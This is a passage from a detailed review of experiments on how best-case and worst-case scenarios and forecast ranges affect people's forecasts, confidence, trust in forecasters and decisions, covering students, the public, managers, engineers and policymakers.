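The implied standard deviations in the table come from a short calculation. Suppose a student forecasts 140 units and is 80% sure that demand will be within 5% of that. Five percent of 140 is 7, so she has given 80% to the range from 133 to 147, which is 14 units wide. On a normal curve centred on her forecast, the middle 80% is 2.56 standard deviations wide:

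implied standard deviation = 14 / 2.56 ≈ 5.5 units

The true spread was 12.5 or 25, so she underestimated it by more than half. If she had known this but kept her forecast of 140, she would have given a probability of about 42% for a steady product and 22% for a variable one.

Goodwin and colleagues wanted to know whether scenarios correct a spread that is too narrow, so they centred the curve on the student's own forecast. It would be simpler to compare her 80% with the real chance that demand falls between 133 and 147, which is about 22% even for a steady product because demand actually centres on 125. But that figure reflects both a spread that is too narrow and a forecast that is too high.

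The scenarios did not correct this underestimation. Only 6 of the 408 implied standard deviations were too high, and the average underestimate did not differ significantly between the groups. The averages in the table are nearly the same for steady and variable products, as if the students had ignored how much the charts varied.

Lawrence and Makridakis (1989), in *Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals*, found that the forecast ranges given by 350 MBA students responded too little to the randomness in a series. The researchers had expected the students to base their ranges on the highest and lowest past values. Instead, the students seemed to imagine the steepest paths the line could take from its last point, and on a chart with no trend those paths were nearly flat.

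The calculation estimates spread from students' stated confidence, so it can't show whether the two changed independently, which limits comparison with the other experiments. Peterson and Pitz's results would suggest that scenarios made the students both surer of their forecasts and more aware of what could happen, but one question could not have shown this. Scenario pairs did not significantly change how likely students thought their forecasts were to be close.

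*Judgmental adjustments and scenario use* (Önkal, Gönül and Goodwin, 2020), conference slides by the same three researchers, lists "Scenarios reduce overconfidence" among the findings of this experiment. The published figures don't support that, and the published paper concludes the opposite.

Having to give a point forecast may have kept the implied spreads narrow. Goodwin and colleagues note that people who have just committed to a number may stay close to it when they consider other outcomes. Decision-makers often have to commit to a number too, since a board that has read a best case and a worst case still needs a figure for the budget.

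### How the latest figure decided which scenario counted

The average direction of the errors did not differ significantly between the groups, so the scenarios had pushed some forecasts up and others down. This is evidence against wishful thinking as an explanation for the larger errors. Goodwin and colleagues cite Newby-Clark and others (2000) for the possibility that forecasters prefer optimistic scenarios and ignore pessimistic ones, but students who did this would have forecast too high on average.

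The direction depended on the last point on the chart. People who extend a chart by eye tend to give too much weight to the latest value, even when it is high or low by chance. Goodwin and colleagues fitted a statistical model to see how far each forecast moved with the gap between the last observation and the average of the series. Call that gap d. For the steadier products, the fitted equations are:

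without scenarios: forecast = 122.7 + 1.06d

with scenarios: forecast = 126.0 + 1.52d

The ideal forecast would not depend on d. Students without scenarios moved their forecasts about one unit for every unit of d, which amounts to expecting next week to look like this week. Students with scenarios moved theirs about 1.5 units, which means their forecasts went past the latest value and they expected the movement to continue.

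Product K averaged 121.6 units over the 20 weeks but fell to 99 in the last one, so d was about −22.6. The right answer was 125, but the equations predict a forecast of about 99 from a student who saw only the chart and about 92 from one who had also read the scenarios.

Goodwin and colleagues think students paid attention to the scenario that matched the latest movement and discounted the one that contradicted it. After a bad week, the supplier dispute seemed to explain the fall, and the good reviews seemed irrelevant. After a good week, the reviews would have seemed to explain the rise. Other research has found that people given several clues tend to ignore those that conflict with the rest, and here the last point on the chart matched only one of the two scenarios.

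This explanation fits the data, but nobody measured which scenario the students were thinking about, and no group read only the optimistic or only the pessimistic scenario. If discounting is the right explanation, a student who read only the supplier dispute after a bad week should have forecast about as low as one who read both scenarios. Another possible explanation is that any story about change, whatever its direction, makes people more likely to see a trend in random movements.

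If the explanation is right, giving readers both a best case and a worst case doesn't make them weigh the two equally. A board member who has just read that battery prices fell last quarter may take the best case as confirmation and skim the worst case. After a quarter of rising prices, she could do the reverse with the same document.

### From worse forecasts to worse decisions

The students could make 750 units in all, and Goodwin and colleagues judged their production plans by expected sales and by service level, which here is the average chance of having enough stock to meet all the demand for a product. The two goals conflict. Making 125 units of each of the six products gives the highest expected sales but a service level of only 50%. Making 150 units of five products and none of the sixth raises the service level to 76.9% but lowers expected sales by about 75 units.

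Students who saw no scenarios (the control group) made plans with an average service level of 44.9% and expected sales of 665 units. The averages were 42.2% and 628 units for students given the mild pair of scenarios, and 42.6% and 643 units for those given the strong pair. The control group did better on both goals, by margins that look small but were statistically significant. Taking both goals together, a control-group plan was on average better than about 12.6 of the 23 mild-pair plans, while a mild-pair plan was on average better than only 3.4 of the 23 control-group plans.

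To find the cause, the researchers replaced each student's point forecasts with Forecast Pro's. They kept the margin the student had added to or subtracted from the forecast when deciding how much to make, and adjusted the plans to use all 750 units. The groups then no longer differed significantly, which suggests that the scenarios had harmed decisions through their effect on the point forecasts. One corrected average, 698.5 units sold, slightly exceeds the researchers' calculated maximum of 695.8, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

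The students hadn't noticed any harm. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated how useful the scenarios were for constructing forecasts at 4.4 for the mild pair and 4.3 for the strong pair. A company that asks managers whether its scenarios were helpful could get equally positive answers without learning whether the forecasts had improved.

Scenarios did better in an experiment where people chose between strategies. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017), participants recommended a way to manage a fishery with several objectives and a very uncertain future, using a decision tool that presented the future either as scenarios or as a forecast. Both groups explored the options in much the same way, but the scenario group more often chose a **robust option**, one that does acceptably well in all the scenarios considered.

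Differences between the tasks could explain the results. Students in the phone experiment had to reduce two stories to one number before they could plan production, and the stories distorted that number. Participants in the fishery experiment could look for a strategy that worked across the whole range of uncertainties, without having to decide which future was coming. Scenarios may therefore be more useful for comparing options than for making a forecast, though one experiment of each kind is limited evidence.

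### The contrast effect

A forecaster might avoid the problem of the single number by asking about each scenario separately. She could ask a board member, "If the worst case comes true, what will a battery pack cost?" and then ask the same about the best case. Planners do something similar when they use scenarios to set the ends of a range.

Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues (2019), in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting when assessing the implications of worst- and best-case scenarios*, ran two experiments on such questions, using product demand and a stock market index. Some participants read only the scenario they had to assess, and others also read an opposite one. In principle, reading the opposite scenario should make no difference, because the two describe different futures. The effect of a graphite shortage on prices, for example, doesn't depend on whether the reader has also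 heard about cheap sodium cells.

People who assessed a best case made more positive forecasts if they had also seen a worst case, and people who assessed a worst case made more negative ones if they had also seen a best case. This is a **contrast effect**, in which seeing an opposite scenario changes how people judge the one they are assessing. People were also more confident in their forecast for a given scenario when they had seen both.

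Suppose board members who read only one battery scenario expect a price of $40 in the best case and $100 in the worst. Members who read both scenarios might say $35 and $110. The range has grown from $60 to $75, although nobody has learned anything about batteries. Since people's ranges are usually too narrow, the extra width could make them more accurate, but only by luck. It comes from how the scenarios look side by side, not from evidence about how uncertain prices are.

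The higher confidence is about the link between a scenario and a price. A member who is surer that packs will cost $110 if the graphite shortage happens is not necessarily surer that the shortage will happen.

The contrast effect seems to conflict with the phone experiment, where students apparently discounted one of the two scenarios. The results may differ because the participants were asked different questions. The students had to give a single forecast, so they could ignore the scenario that didn't fit. People who must assume that a scenario is true can't ignore it, and they compare it with the opposite scenario.

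After the phone experiment, Goodwin and colleagues suggested giving the optimistic and pessimistic scenarios to two independent groups, so that each scenario would be properly considered. That should also remove the contrast effect, since neither group would see the opposite scenario. But if people's ranges are too narrow to begin with, the contrast effect was the only thing widening them, and removing it would make the forecasts worse.

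### Scenarios beside a supplied forecast

The students in the phone experiment made their own forecasts from a chart, but in many companies software produces a forecast and a planner decides whether to change it. Önkal, Sayim and Gönül (2013) studied this situation in *Scenarios as channels of forecast advice*. They gave every participant a time series and a model's forecast, and gave some a best-case scenario, a worst-case scenario or both. Participants then made point forecasts and their own best-case and worst-case forecasts, first alone and then in groups.

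Goodwin and colleagues report that the scenarios raised confidence here too, when people gave their forecasts as ranges. According to the 2020 slides, people given scenarios also made smaller changes to the forecasts they received.

People may have made smaller changes to the model's numbers because a story made them trust the model more, or because good and bad news together gave them no clear reason to raise or lower the forecasts. Whether smaller changes help depends on how good the model is. In the phone experiment, Forecast Pro was much more accurate than all three groups of students, so they would have done better to leave its forecasts alone. With a poor model, scenarios that discourage planners from correcting it would do harm.

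Önkal and colleagues also describe a later experiment with 118 people. Each received charts for 18 phones, a model's forecast for each and a scenario that was either optimistic or pessimistic and either mildly or strongly worded. People gave a point forecast, the highest and lowest values they expected, and a "hit probability", the chance that demand would fall between those two values. A pair of scenarios alone doesn't include this probability, which is needed to check people's calibration.

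People who read only one scenario responded to the strength of its wording as well as its direction. In the phone experiment, students who read both sides had shown no significant response to strength. The products and tasks differed somewhat, so the comparison isn't clean, but the difference in results is what one would expect if a second scenario made the wording of the first matter less.

The researchers then formed 59 two-person teams, each with one member who had read optimistic scenarios and one who had read pessimistic ones, and asked each team to agree on a forecast. Each member had already made a forecast from their own scenarios alone. The effect of a strongly optimistic scenario now depended on whether the other member's scenario was mildly or strongly pessimistic.

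## Experiments on how readers judge a forecast with bounds

In most of the experiments so far, people read scenarios and then gave their own numerical estimates. Ministers and board members more often receive someone else's forecast and have to decide how far to believe it. Researchers have studied that decision mainly by asking members of the public how much they trust a forecast and the people behind it. Higher trust doesn't mean that the forecaster is better calibrated, and participants had no record of past forecasts to check.

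### Best and worst cases for the sea level

Howe, MacInnis and colleagues (2019), in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists’ predictions*, came closest to testing a best-case scenario paired with a worst-case one. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,174 American adults. Everyone read that scientists expected global warming to raise sea levels by about 4 feet over the next 100 years. Some read only that, others also read a worst case of as much as 7 feet, and others read both the worst case and a best case of as little as 1 foot.

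People who read both the best and worst cases trusted the scientists more, and were more willing to accept their message, than people who read only the 4-foot figure. The worst case alone had no such effect. According to *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm*, Stanford University's press release about the study, the share of people reporting high trust was 7.9 percentage points higher with both cases than with the single figure. The findings held regardless of education and political party.

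This is hard to reconcile with the **confidence heuristic**, the tendency to find people more persuasive when they sound sure. *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, an essay by one of the researchers, suggests that the public already knows the future is uncertain. For example, people who hear that the day's high will be 67°F expect a temperature close to that. A scientist who gives a range is therefore only acknowledging uncertainty that her listeners already assumed.

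It is less clear why the worst case alone didn't help. Giesbrecht, in *Striking the Right Degree of Uncertainty for Communicating Global Warming Impacts*, mentions earlier work suggesting that a worst case can make audiences feel manipulated. Including the best case may have been a sign of good faith, since a scientist who wanted to frighten people would be unlikely to mention a rise of only 1 foot. Or readers may have liked having more information. People who read both cases thought sea-level rise was a more serious problem than people who read only the 4-foot figure did, so they don't seem to have focused on the comforting case, a risk raised in earlier studies.

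All these messages included the 4-foot figure, so the study tested bounds around a point forecast, not best and worst cases alone. The messages also gave no probabilities. Readers trusted the scientists more even though they couldn't tell whether 1 to 7 feet covered half of the possible outcomes or nearly all of them.

### Uncertainty without bounds

Half of the respondents also read a statement that global warming would make storms more intense, that the sea could surge as high as 20 feet along hundreds of miles of coastline, and that this could worsen the damage in unpredictable ways. With this addition, the scientists were admitting that nobody could quantify the full effect of sea-level rise.

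The storm statement eliminated the gain in trust from showing both cases. Stanford University reports that the share of people with high trust fell to 4.9 percentage points below the share among those who read only the single figure. According to Giesbrecht, the statement made no difference among people who read only the single figure or only the worst case.

It is safer to say that the gain disappeared than that trust fell below its starting point. If the six groups were equal in size, each had about 196 people. If about a third of people report high trust, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 9 points, so chance could easily produce a fall of 4.9 points. The rise of 7.9 points is also just within that margin in a raw comparison, though Howe and colleagues found an effect in their own analysis. They claim only that the storm statement eliminated the gain.

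The researchers attribute the loss to the admission that some uncertainty is irreducible. The experiment can't establish this, because the statement also introduced a new and frightening danger. It may also have seemed to contradict the forecast, since people had just read that the sea could rise by at most 7 feet before they read about surges of 20 feet. The two figures measure different things, but a hurried reader could miss that. A cleaner test would tell readers that some influences have no known bounds without describing a disaster.

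In *Climate uncertainty communication*, a commentary on the study, Ho and Budescu (2019) conclude that how scientists communicate uncertainty can affect the public's trust and acceptance. Howe suggests more specifically in the press release that scientists could emphasize uncertainty that has predictable bounds and avoid overwhelming people with uncertainty that nobody can quantify.

That is reasonable advice for winning trust, but it could serve a decision-maker badly. Suppose the battery adviser gives the minister her range of $35–110 and adds that a war could disrupt supplies in ways she can't quantify. She has told him more of what she knows, but he may now trust her less. If she leaves the war out, he may trust her more but assume that the worst possible price is $110.

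### Honest but less competent

Long before the sea-level study, American officials assumed that explaining uncertainty would increase public confidence in them. Johnson and Slovic (1994), in *Explaining Uncertainty in Health Risk Assessment*, tested this assumption for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They wrote mock newspaper stories in which the EPA estimated the risk of cancer from "butydin", an invented chemical, or "zydin", an invented radioactive gas.

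In one study, 272 people recruited through a university newspaper each read one story. Some stories gave only the government's estimate of a risk, such as one in a thousand. Others added that the true risk could be as low as a tenth of the estimate, a thousandth of it, or zero. The range had no detectable effect on readers' opinions, perhaps because few of them took it in. Of the readers who noticed a risk estimate in a story with no range, 58.5% wrongly said the government had given one.

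Readers did think the agency was more honest when it reported a risk of one in a thousand rather than one in a million. They may find bad news from an official source more believable than good news, although giving only the worst case did not make readers believe the climate scientists more.

Johnson and Slovic then made the range easier to notice, with a separate paragraph and a simple graphic. They tentatively concluded from the whole project that discussing uncertainty made the agency seem more honest but also less competent. A single question about trust could hide these opposing effects. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) quote a later remark by Johnson and Slovic that the impression of honesty did not seem to offset the doubts about competence.

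van der Bles and colleagues ran five experiments of their own, with 5,780 people in all. These concerned present or past facts, such as how many people were unemployed, and not forecasts. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read about British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or past global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 people out of work. Others also saw a minimum and a maximum, here 1,413,000 and 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

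| What readers saw | Perceived uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate with a numerical range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate with a verbal caution | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The numerical range made the number seem less certain without significantly reducing trust in the number or the writers. The verbal caution reduced trust in both. When the researchers pooled their four online experiments, they found that numerical ranges slightly reduced trust in the number, by 0.15 standard deviations, but barely changed trust in the source (a drop of 0.03). Verbal cautions reduced trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21.

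One experiment used a news article about a fall in unemployment, estimated at 116,000 with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. Readers who saw both the estimate and the range trusted the number about as much as those who saw only the estimate. Readers who saw only the range trusted it less, by about half a point. Neither group's trust in the civil servants who produced the figures differed significantly from the control group's. An adviser who gives a best and a worst case but no best guess may therefore reduce trust in the forecast, even if people still trust her as much as before.

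Readers paid little attention to the width of the range. When the researchers halved or doubled it in another experiment, readers found the number about equally uncertain at all three widths. Trust was slightly higher for the narrowest range than for the original, and did not differ significantly between the original and the widest. Yet halving a 95% range reduces its coverage to about 67%, assuming a normal distribution. A well-calibrated forecaster could therefore become much less accurate about her uncertainty by narrowing her bounds, and readers would trust her as much as before or slightly more.

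The BBC let the researchers repeat the test on its live news website in October 2019. The article reported that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, and some of the 1,531 readers who took part were also told that the true figure was between 3.7% and 4.1%. Those who saw the range thought the figure slightly less certain, but their trust in it and in the statisticians did not detectably change.

### Knowable facts and matters of chance

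In the sea-level study, bounds raised readers' trust, but in the British studies they left it roughly unchanged. The difference in topic may explain this. Someone could in principle count the unemployed exactly, so a range suggests an incomplete count, while nobody can know the sea level a century from now.

*Evaluating Point and Range Predictions Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty* (Rude, Fox and Hershfield, 2023), a set of conference slides, describes a study in which 299 online participants were asked to imagine choosing between two financial advisers. One adviser said that a $2,500 investment would be worth $6,000 in ten years, and the other said $5,000 to $7,000. Participants judged which estimate was more credible, accurate, honest, realistic and carefully considered. They also rated how much the outcome depended on chance and to what extent someone could know it in advance.

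The more random the outcome seemed, the more people favoured the range, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.43 for investments, builders' bids and climate projections. To test whether the perception of chance was causing the preference, Rude and colleagues showed 700 people a company's share performance as either absolute changes, which make the price look more knowable, or relative changes, which make it look more random. People who saw the relative changes leaned more towards hiring a trader who gave a range.

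In June 2023, 199 people judged others' statements about the total points scored in a basketball game. The statements ranged from exactly 203 points to anything between 140 and 260. Participants thought better of people who gave narrower answers about a game already played, but for that night's game they preferred ranges that were neither very narrow nor very wide.

Based on the congruence principle of Du and colleagues, we would expect a similar pattern among investors. The researchers also analysed 11 years of earnings forecasts and found that firms with more uncertain earnings were more likely to issue ranges. Investors therefore have some evidence for taking a range as a sign that a company is hard to predict, and they needn't conclude that its managers are poor forecasters.

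A minister who thinks a good analyst could work out the 2035 battery price from mining contracts may have more confidence in an adviser who forecasts a single price of $60. If he thinks the price depends largely on luck, he may prefer a range of $45–85, though the basketball results suggest he could find $35–110 too wide. These predictions extrapolate from studies of online participants, most of whom had no money or career at stake in the forecast.

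### Two forecasters side by side

Howe and colleagues and van der Bles and colleagues gave each person only one message. When people see a wide and a narrow range together, they usually judge the forecaster who gave the wide one less favorably because of the difference.

In one of Løhre and colleagues' experiments, 302 people compared two teams' predictions of temperature and sea level. On average, they rated the expertise of the team with the narrow temperature range at 3.8 and the team with the wide range at 2.8. The gap was almost the same for sea level. Most people chose the narrow prediction when asked which conveyed more certainty, but other participants, asked which was more certain to be correct, mostly chose the wide one.

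In *The boundary effect* (2018), Teigen, Løhre and Hohle had 250 Americans read about two geologists predicting how far lava would flow from a volcano. One gave a range of 25–35 km and the other a much wider range with a maximum of 55 km. About 88% of the participants thought the first geologist was more certain, and 87% thought he used more advanced models. Telling people that both geologists considered 30 km most likely made no difference.

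In a second experiment, the geologists stated probabilities. One gave a 50% probability that a flood would reach 4–7 km, and the other gave a 90% probability that it would reach 2–9 km. This time, 87% of participants thought the geologist with the wide range was more certain, and 58% thought he had the more advanced models. The comparison with the lava experiment isn't perfect, because the subject changed too, but it suggests that stating a probability can keep readers from judging a forecaster harshly for giving a wide range. Best-case and worst-case scenarios normally don't come with stated probabilities.

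### What readers assume between the bounds

Some people treat everything inside an uncertainty range as equally likely, a finding for which Teigen and colleagues cite Dieckmann and others (2015).

Under this assumption, the minister could trust the battery adviser's forecast completely and still reject a storage scheme that the adviser considers fairly safe. The scheme loses money if the price is above $90. If every price from $35 to $110 is equally likely, the chance of that is 20/75, or 27%, but the adviser gives only a 10% chance to a price above $85. The chance of a price between $45 and $85 would be 53%, while the adviser puts it at 80%.

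Other readers interpret a range according to what they already believe. Van der Bles and colleagues mention research in which Americans' prior views on climate change and gun laws influenced how they interpreted the distribution behind a numerical range. In the British migration experiment, by contrast, attitudes to immigration did not change how people responded to a range around the official figure. Prior beliefs may therefore affect which part of a range people think is likely without affecting whether they trust its source.

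In *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems*, Sarma, Hedayati and Kay (2025) studied what people do when several forecasts disagree. Participants had to decide whether to send blankets to farmers in Peru whose alpacas could die in the cold. Sending blankets cost $1,000. Not sending them cost $5,000 if the temperature fell to freezing and nothing otherwise. If a single forecast gives a probability p of freezing, the expected cost of not sending blankets is $5,000 × p, so sending them minimizes expected cost when p is at least 20%.

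Several forecasts don't yield one agreed answer. Suppose seven agencies put the chance of freezing at 41%, 30%, 24%, 17%, 10%, 7% and 6%. Someone who counts them equally gets an average of 19% and keeps the blankets. Someone who considers only the best and worst forecasts can weigh them with the **optimism–pessimism rule**:

weighted chance = γ × (chance in the best forecast) + (1 − γ) × (chance in the worst forecast)

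Here γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the best forecast. With equal weights, the result is 0.5 × 6% + 0.5 × 41%, or 23.5%, and she sends the blankets. Keeping them would make sense only if she gave the best forecast more than 60% of the weight.

Sarma and colleagues estimated γ from people's choices. The 156 people in their first experiment each began by making 18 decisions based on single forecasts, which let the researchers adjust for any general tendency to send blankets too readily. Participants then saw either seven evenly spaced forecasts or only the outer bounds of the set. In both groups, people tended to give the worst forecast more weight than the best one.

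The results changed when most forecasts agreed. In a second experiment with 142 people, 19 forecasts lay close to one bound and a single forecast formed the other. People mainly followed the cluster and discounted the outlier, though they were still somewhat cautious on average. A reader of a scenario pair has no cluster to follow, so the worst case may influence them more than it would next to a set of ordinary forecasts. But these participants saw a full probability curve for each forecast or for each bound, which gave them much more information than two stories would. It is also unclear from their choices whether they thought the worst forecast was more likely to be true or wanted to guard against it.

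### The boundary effect

Bounds also affect a forecaster's reputation after the outcome is known. After asking people about the two geologists, Teigen and colleagues told them how far the lava had flowed and asked them to rate each prediction from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely correct).

The geologist with the wide range scored 5.3 when the lava reached 45 km and 5.5 when it reached 55 km, the upper limit of his range. His score fell to 4.1 when it reached 65 km. The other geologist, whose range ended at 35 km, scored between 2.3 and 3.2. Teigen and colleagues use the term **boundary effect** for this tendency to judge a forecast by whether the outcome falls inside the range and pay little attention to how far it is from the middle.

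Stating the probabilities did not remove the effect. In the flood experiment, the 50% range of 4–7 km and the 90% range of 2–9 km could both have come from the same underlying forecast. People told that the water had reached 2, 3, 8 or 9 km rated the wide range 6.1 on average and the narrow one 3.2. But the outcome should fall outside a geologist's 50% ranges half the time. Participants had used the probabilities to judge which geologist was more certain, but then seemed to ignore them when judging who was right.

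Readers rated a wide range that included the outcome above a narrow one that missed it, even when the narrow forecast had the closer best guess. In an experiment with 170 Norwegian psychology students, some read that a flood would reach between 2 and 8 km, most likely 5, and others read that it would reach between 5 and 7 km, most likely 6. The flood reached 8 km. Across this question and a similar one about a volcano, the students rated the narrow forecasts at about 3.4 and the wide ones at about 4.9. Each student saw only one width, so the effect doesn't depend on comparing two experts. It also doesn't seem to come from difficulty with numbers, because the more numerate students distinguished even more sharply between the two widths.

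The most useful experiment for advisers measured trust as well as perceived accuracy. Another 180 students read that one hydrologist expected a Norwegian lake to rise by 40 cm and another expected a rise of 20–60 cm. Before learning the actual rise, 59% thought the hydrologist who gave a single number was more certain, and 20% chose the one who gave a range. After learning it, the students rated each forecast's accuracy, the hydrologists' expertise, and how far they would trust them in future. The researchers averaged the expertise and trust ratings because they were so similar.

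| Actual rise | Accuracy of "40 cm" | Accuracy of "20–60 cm" | Expertise and trust after "40 cm" | Expertise and trust after "20–60 cm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cm | 6.5 | 5.7 | 6.2 | 5.2 |
| 50 cm | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| 60 cm | 3.6 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| 70 cm | 2.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 4.3 |

The hydrologist who gave a single number earned one point more trust than her colleague who gave a range if her number was exactly right, but her rating fell steadily as the error grew. Her colleague's rating hardly changed until the water passed 60 cm. These ratings fit the suggestion by Teigen and colleagues that a wide range may seem less informative when a forecaster issues it but look like the better forecast in retrospect. Technology forecasts are seldom exactly right, so over an adviser's career, the trust that a range protects afterwards could matter more than the first impression it makes,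 at least if listeners remember what she said.

*The effects of presenting imprecise probabilities in intelligence forecasts* found a similar benefit for ranges of probabilities. Participants read mock intelligence reports that gave the chance of an event either as one number or as a range. In hindsight, they tended to blame the source less and find it more credible if it had given a range. The report's narrative evidence also seemed to influence them less when it came with a range than with a single number, which is relevant to scenarios presented as stories.

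A wide interval can protect a forecaster from being judged wrong even if it is poorly calibrated. If the battery adviser gives her 80% interval of $45–85 and the price turns out to be $90, people will probably say she was wrong. They would probably say she was right if she had given $35–110, even though she knew just as much in both cases. A forecaster who cares about her reputation therefore has a reason to make her worst case more extreme, and readers who judge her by one outcome can't tell whether she did so out of caution or because of what she knew.

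Wording can make a bound seem less strict. In a final experiment, 195 students completed two hydrologists' statements about the lake, given an official range of 20–60 cm. Most chose 60 cm, the top of the range, as the rise that "can" occur. Those who did so rated that statement's accuracy at 6.4 when the water rose by 60 cm and at 5.7 when it rose by 70 cm. The students apparently didn't treat what "can" happen as a limit. An adviser who says that battery packs "could cost $110" might therefore keep more credibility if the price turns out to be $120 than one who calls $110 the worst case.

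## Studies of managers, planners and officials

Most people in the experiments so far were students or members of the public, who had nothing to lose by misreading a forecast. A smaller group of studies tested people who use forecasts at work, such as innovation managers, cost engineers, transport planners and national security officials. Few of these studies directly compared forecasts giving a best and a worst case with forecasts giving a single number. Several recorded what people chose but did not ask how confident they were, and either can change without the other.

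### How wide a range managers will accept

Companies usually have more ideas for new products than money to develop them, so project teams pitch to a committee, often with financial projections that include a best and a worst case. *Financial projections in innovation selection* (Avagyan, Camacho and colleagues, 2022) tested how managers respond to these projections in two conjoint experiments, with 745 and 1,680 managers, followed by interviews with 11 senior executives. In a **conjoint experiment**, people judge invented options that differ in several features, and researchers estimate statistically how much each feature affects their judgments.

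Managers saw a project's normal case, either alone or with best and worst cases that were close together or far apart. For a normal case of $30 million, the narrow range spanned $40 million and the wide one $160 million. If each range were centered on the normal case, the narrow one would run from $10 million to $50 million, and the wide one from a loss of $50 million to a gain of $110 million. If outcomes also followed a normal curve, with 90% of them between the bounds, the chance of a loss would be under 1% for the first project and about 27% for the second. A manager who treated the projects as equally risky because they had the same normal case would be mistaken.

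In the first experiment, narrow ranges raised managers' opinion of the team's expertise (regression coefficient 0.16) and wide ranges lowered it (−0.11). This goes against a simple preference for precision, because the normal case alone was more precise than the narrow range but earned the team a lower rating. Managers may have thought that a team giving a narrow range had considered what could go wrong and had it under control. Attribution theory would explain why wide ranges lowered their opinion if they blamed the uncertainty on the team rather than the market.

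In the British unemployment experiments, readers hardly noticed when researchers halved or doubled a range. Avagyan and colleagues used a fourfold difference. Their managers were judging whether to back a project, so they had more reason than the readers to look at the worst case.

Van der Stede, one of the researchers, writes that scenarios can affect the perceived risk of a project differently from the perceived expertise of its team. A committee could admire a team for presenting the worst case and still reject the project because of it. The effect on selection may also depend on whether the project is "core" innovation, aimed at existing products and markets, or "transformational" innovation, aimed at new ones.

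Avagyan and colleagues recommend that companies wanting more transformational projects require every proposal to include a best and worst case with a narrow range between them. Of the firms they surveyed, 79% wanted to select more transformational projects than core ones, and about half of those firms did not require scenarios. For teams with less expertise, they recommend building scenarios analytically instead of intuitively and explaining the project's strategic merit.

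This advice is sensible for a team that wants funding but more doubtful for the company, because the experiments recorded managers' reactions to invented projects and could not show whether results fell inside the ranges. In 57% of the surveyed firms, managers reported that teams presented scenarios that were too wide and too extreme. But managers may be poor judges of what is too wide. *Managerial Recalibrations*, by Boutros, Graham and Harvey, cites a survey over several years in which chief financial officers gave ranges for stock market returns that were far too narrow. An executive with the same habit would probably find a well-calibrated range too wide.

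Suppose two teams pitch equally uncertain projects, each with a normal case of $30 million. One gives an honest range of −$10 million to $70 million, and the other gives $20 million to $40 million. If the committee thinks the second team is more expert, it will tend to fund that team even though it is worse at estimating uncertainty, and other teams will notice. Narrow ranges would then increase the committee's trust in its project teams while making the company's forecasts more overprecise.

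### From a range back to one number

Kreye, Goh and colleagues (2012), in *Approaches to Displaying Information to Assist Decisions under Uncertainty*, tested how cost engineers use a forecast range. The 44 participants, at a one-day conference on estimating costs for defence programmes, saw almost two decades of monthly prices for a raw material, followed by a minimum, medium and maximum forecast. They then estimated the material's cost in 2014 and 2018, gave their reasons and rated their confidence in one of six bands, from 0–20% to 81–100%.

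The researchers randomly assigned each engineer to see the three forecasts as a trend line with three points, as bars, or as a **fan chart**, in which the forecast spreads out as it extends into the future. In the morning, the engineers answered questions using the chart and only general information. In the afternoon, they answered the same questions with an explanation of what the values meant and the assumptions behind them.

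The engineers were free to answer with a range, and the researchers counted even "around £700" as one. Hardly anyone gave one.

| Display | People | Answers given as a range | Gave uncertainty as their reason, morning | Gave uncertainty as their reason, afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-point trend | 13 | 0–8% | 15% | 0% |
| Bar chart | 15 | 0–20% | 13% | 13% |
| Fan chart | 16 | 13–25% | 6% | 75% |

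(The third column gives the lowest and highest shares across the two questionnaires and the two forecast years.)

The fan chart changed the engineers' explanations much more than their answers. In the afternoon, 12 of the 16 engineers who saw it mentioned uncertainty as a reason for their estimate, but only 4 gave a range. The other engineers attended the same conference and showed no such change, so the talks between the two questionnaires are unlikely to explain it. Some engineers evidently understood that the cost was uncertain but still thought their job was to supply a single number.

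The same group also became more confident. For the 2018 estimate, half chose the lowest confidence band in the morning, but only an eighth did after reading the explanation. Extra information raised both confidence and awareness of uncertainty, as Peterson and Pitz had found. But the fan-chart group had started with the lowest confidence, so it had the most room to rise, and 16 people is a small sample. Kreye and colleagues also acknowledge that a confidence rating for a single number is ambiguous, because a cost has practically no chance of matching any exact figure.

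Some engineers allowed for uncertainty by choosing a higher cost. Those who saw the bar chart often chose a cost between the medium and maximum forecasts, and in the afternoon 47% of them described their choice as conservative. These engineers gave extra weight to the highest cost, which is the worst case for a buyer. If a battery engineer adds a safety margin in this way and reports $75 instead of $60, the board may mistake $75 for her forecast, and someone else may add another margin.

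Every display in this experiment included bounds, so the results show what professionals do with a range, but not whether a single figure would have made them more or less confident.

### Officials and confidence intervals

Officials who read research often see a **confidence interval**, a range around an estimated effect that shows how precisely the study measured it. It usually describes an average effect, while a prediction interval describes the outcome of one future case. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) tested how people in development policy use confidence intervals. With the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, they showed policymakers, practitioners and researchers results from aid program evaluations.

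Before seeing any results, policymakers had higher expectations of the programs than practitioners and researchers did. They were also more certain of those expectations, although they said they were less familiar with the programs. Once participants saw the results, they changed their beliefs more in response to good news than to bad news, and were relatively insensitive to the confidence intervals. In *Variance neglect*, Vivalt uses the title phrase to mean giving too little weight to how uncertain an estimate is.

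A calculation shows what the neglect can cost. If an official's prior belief and the error in a study both follow normal distributions, her new belief should be:

new belief = old belief + w × (study result − old belief)

w = (spread of old belief)² / ((spread of old belief)² + (standard error of study)²)

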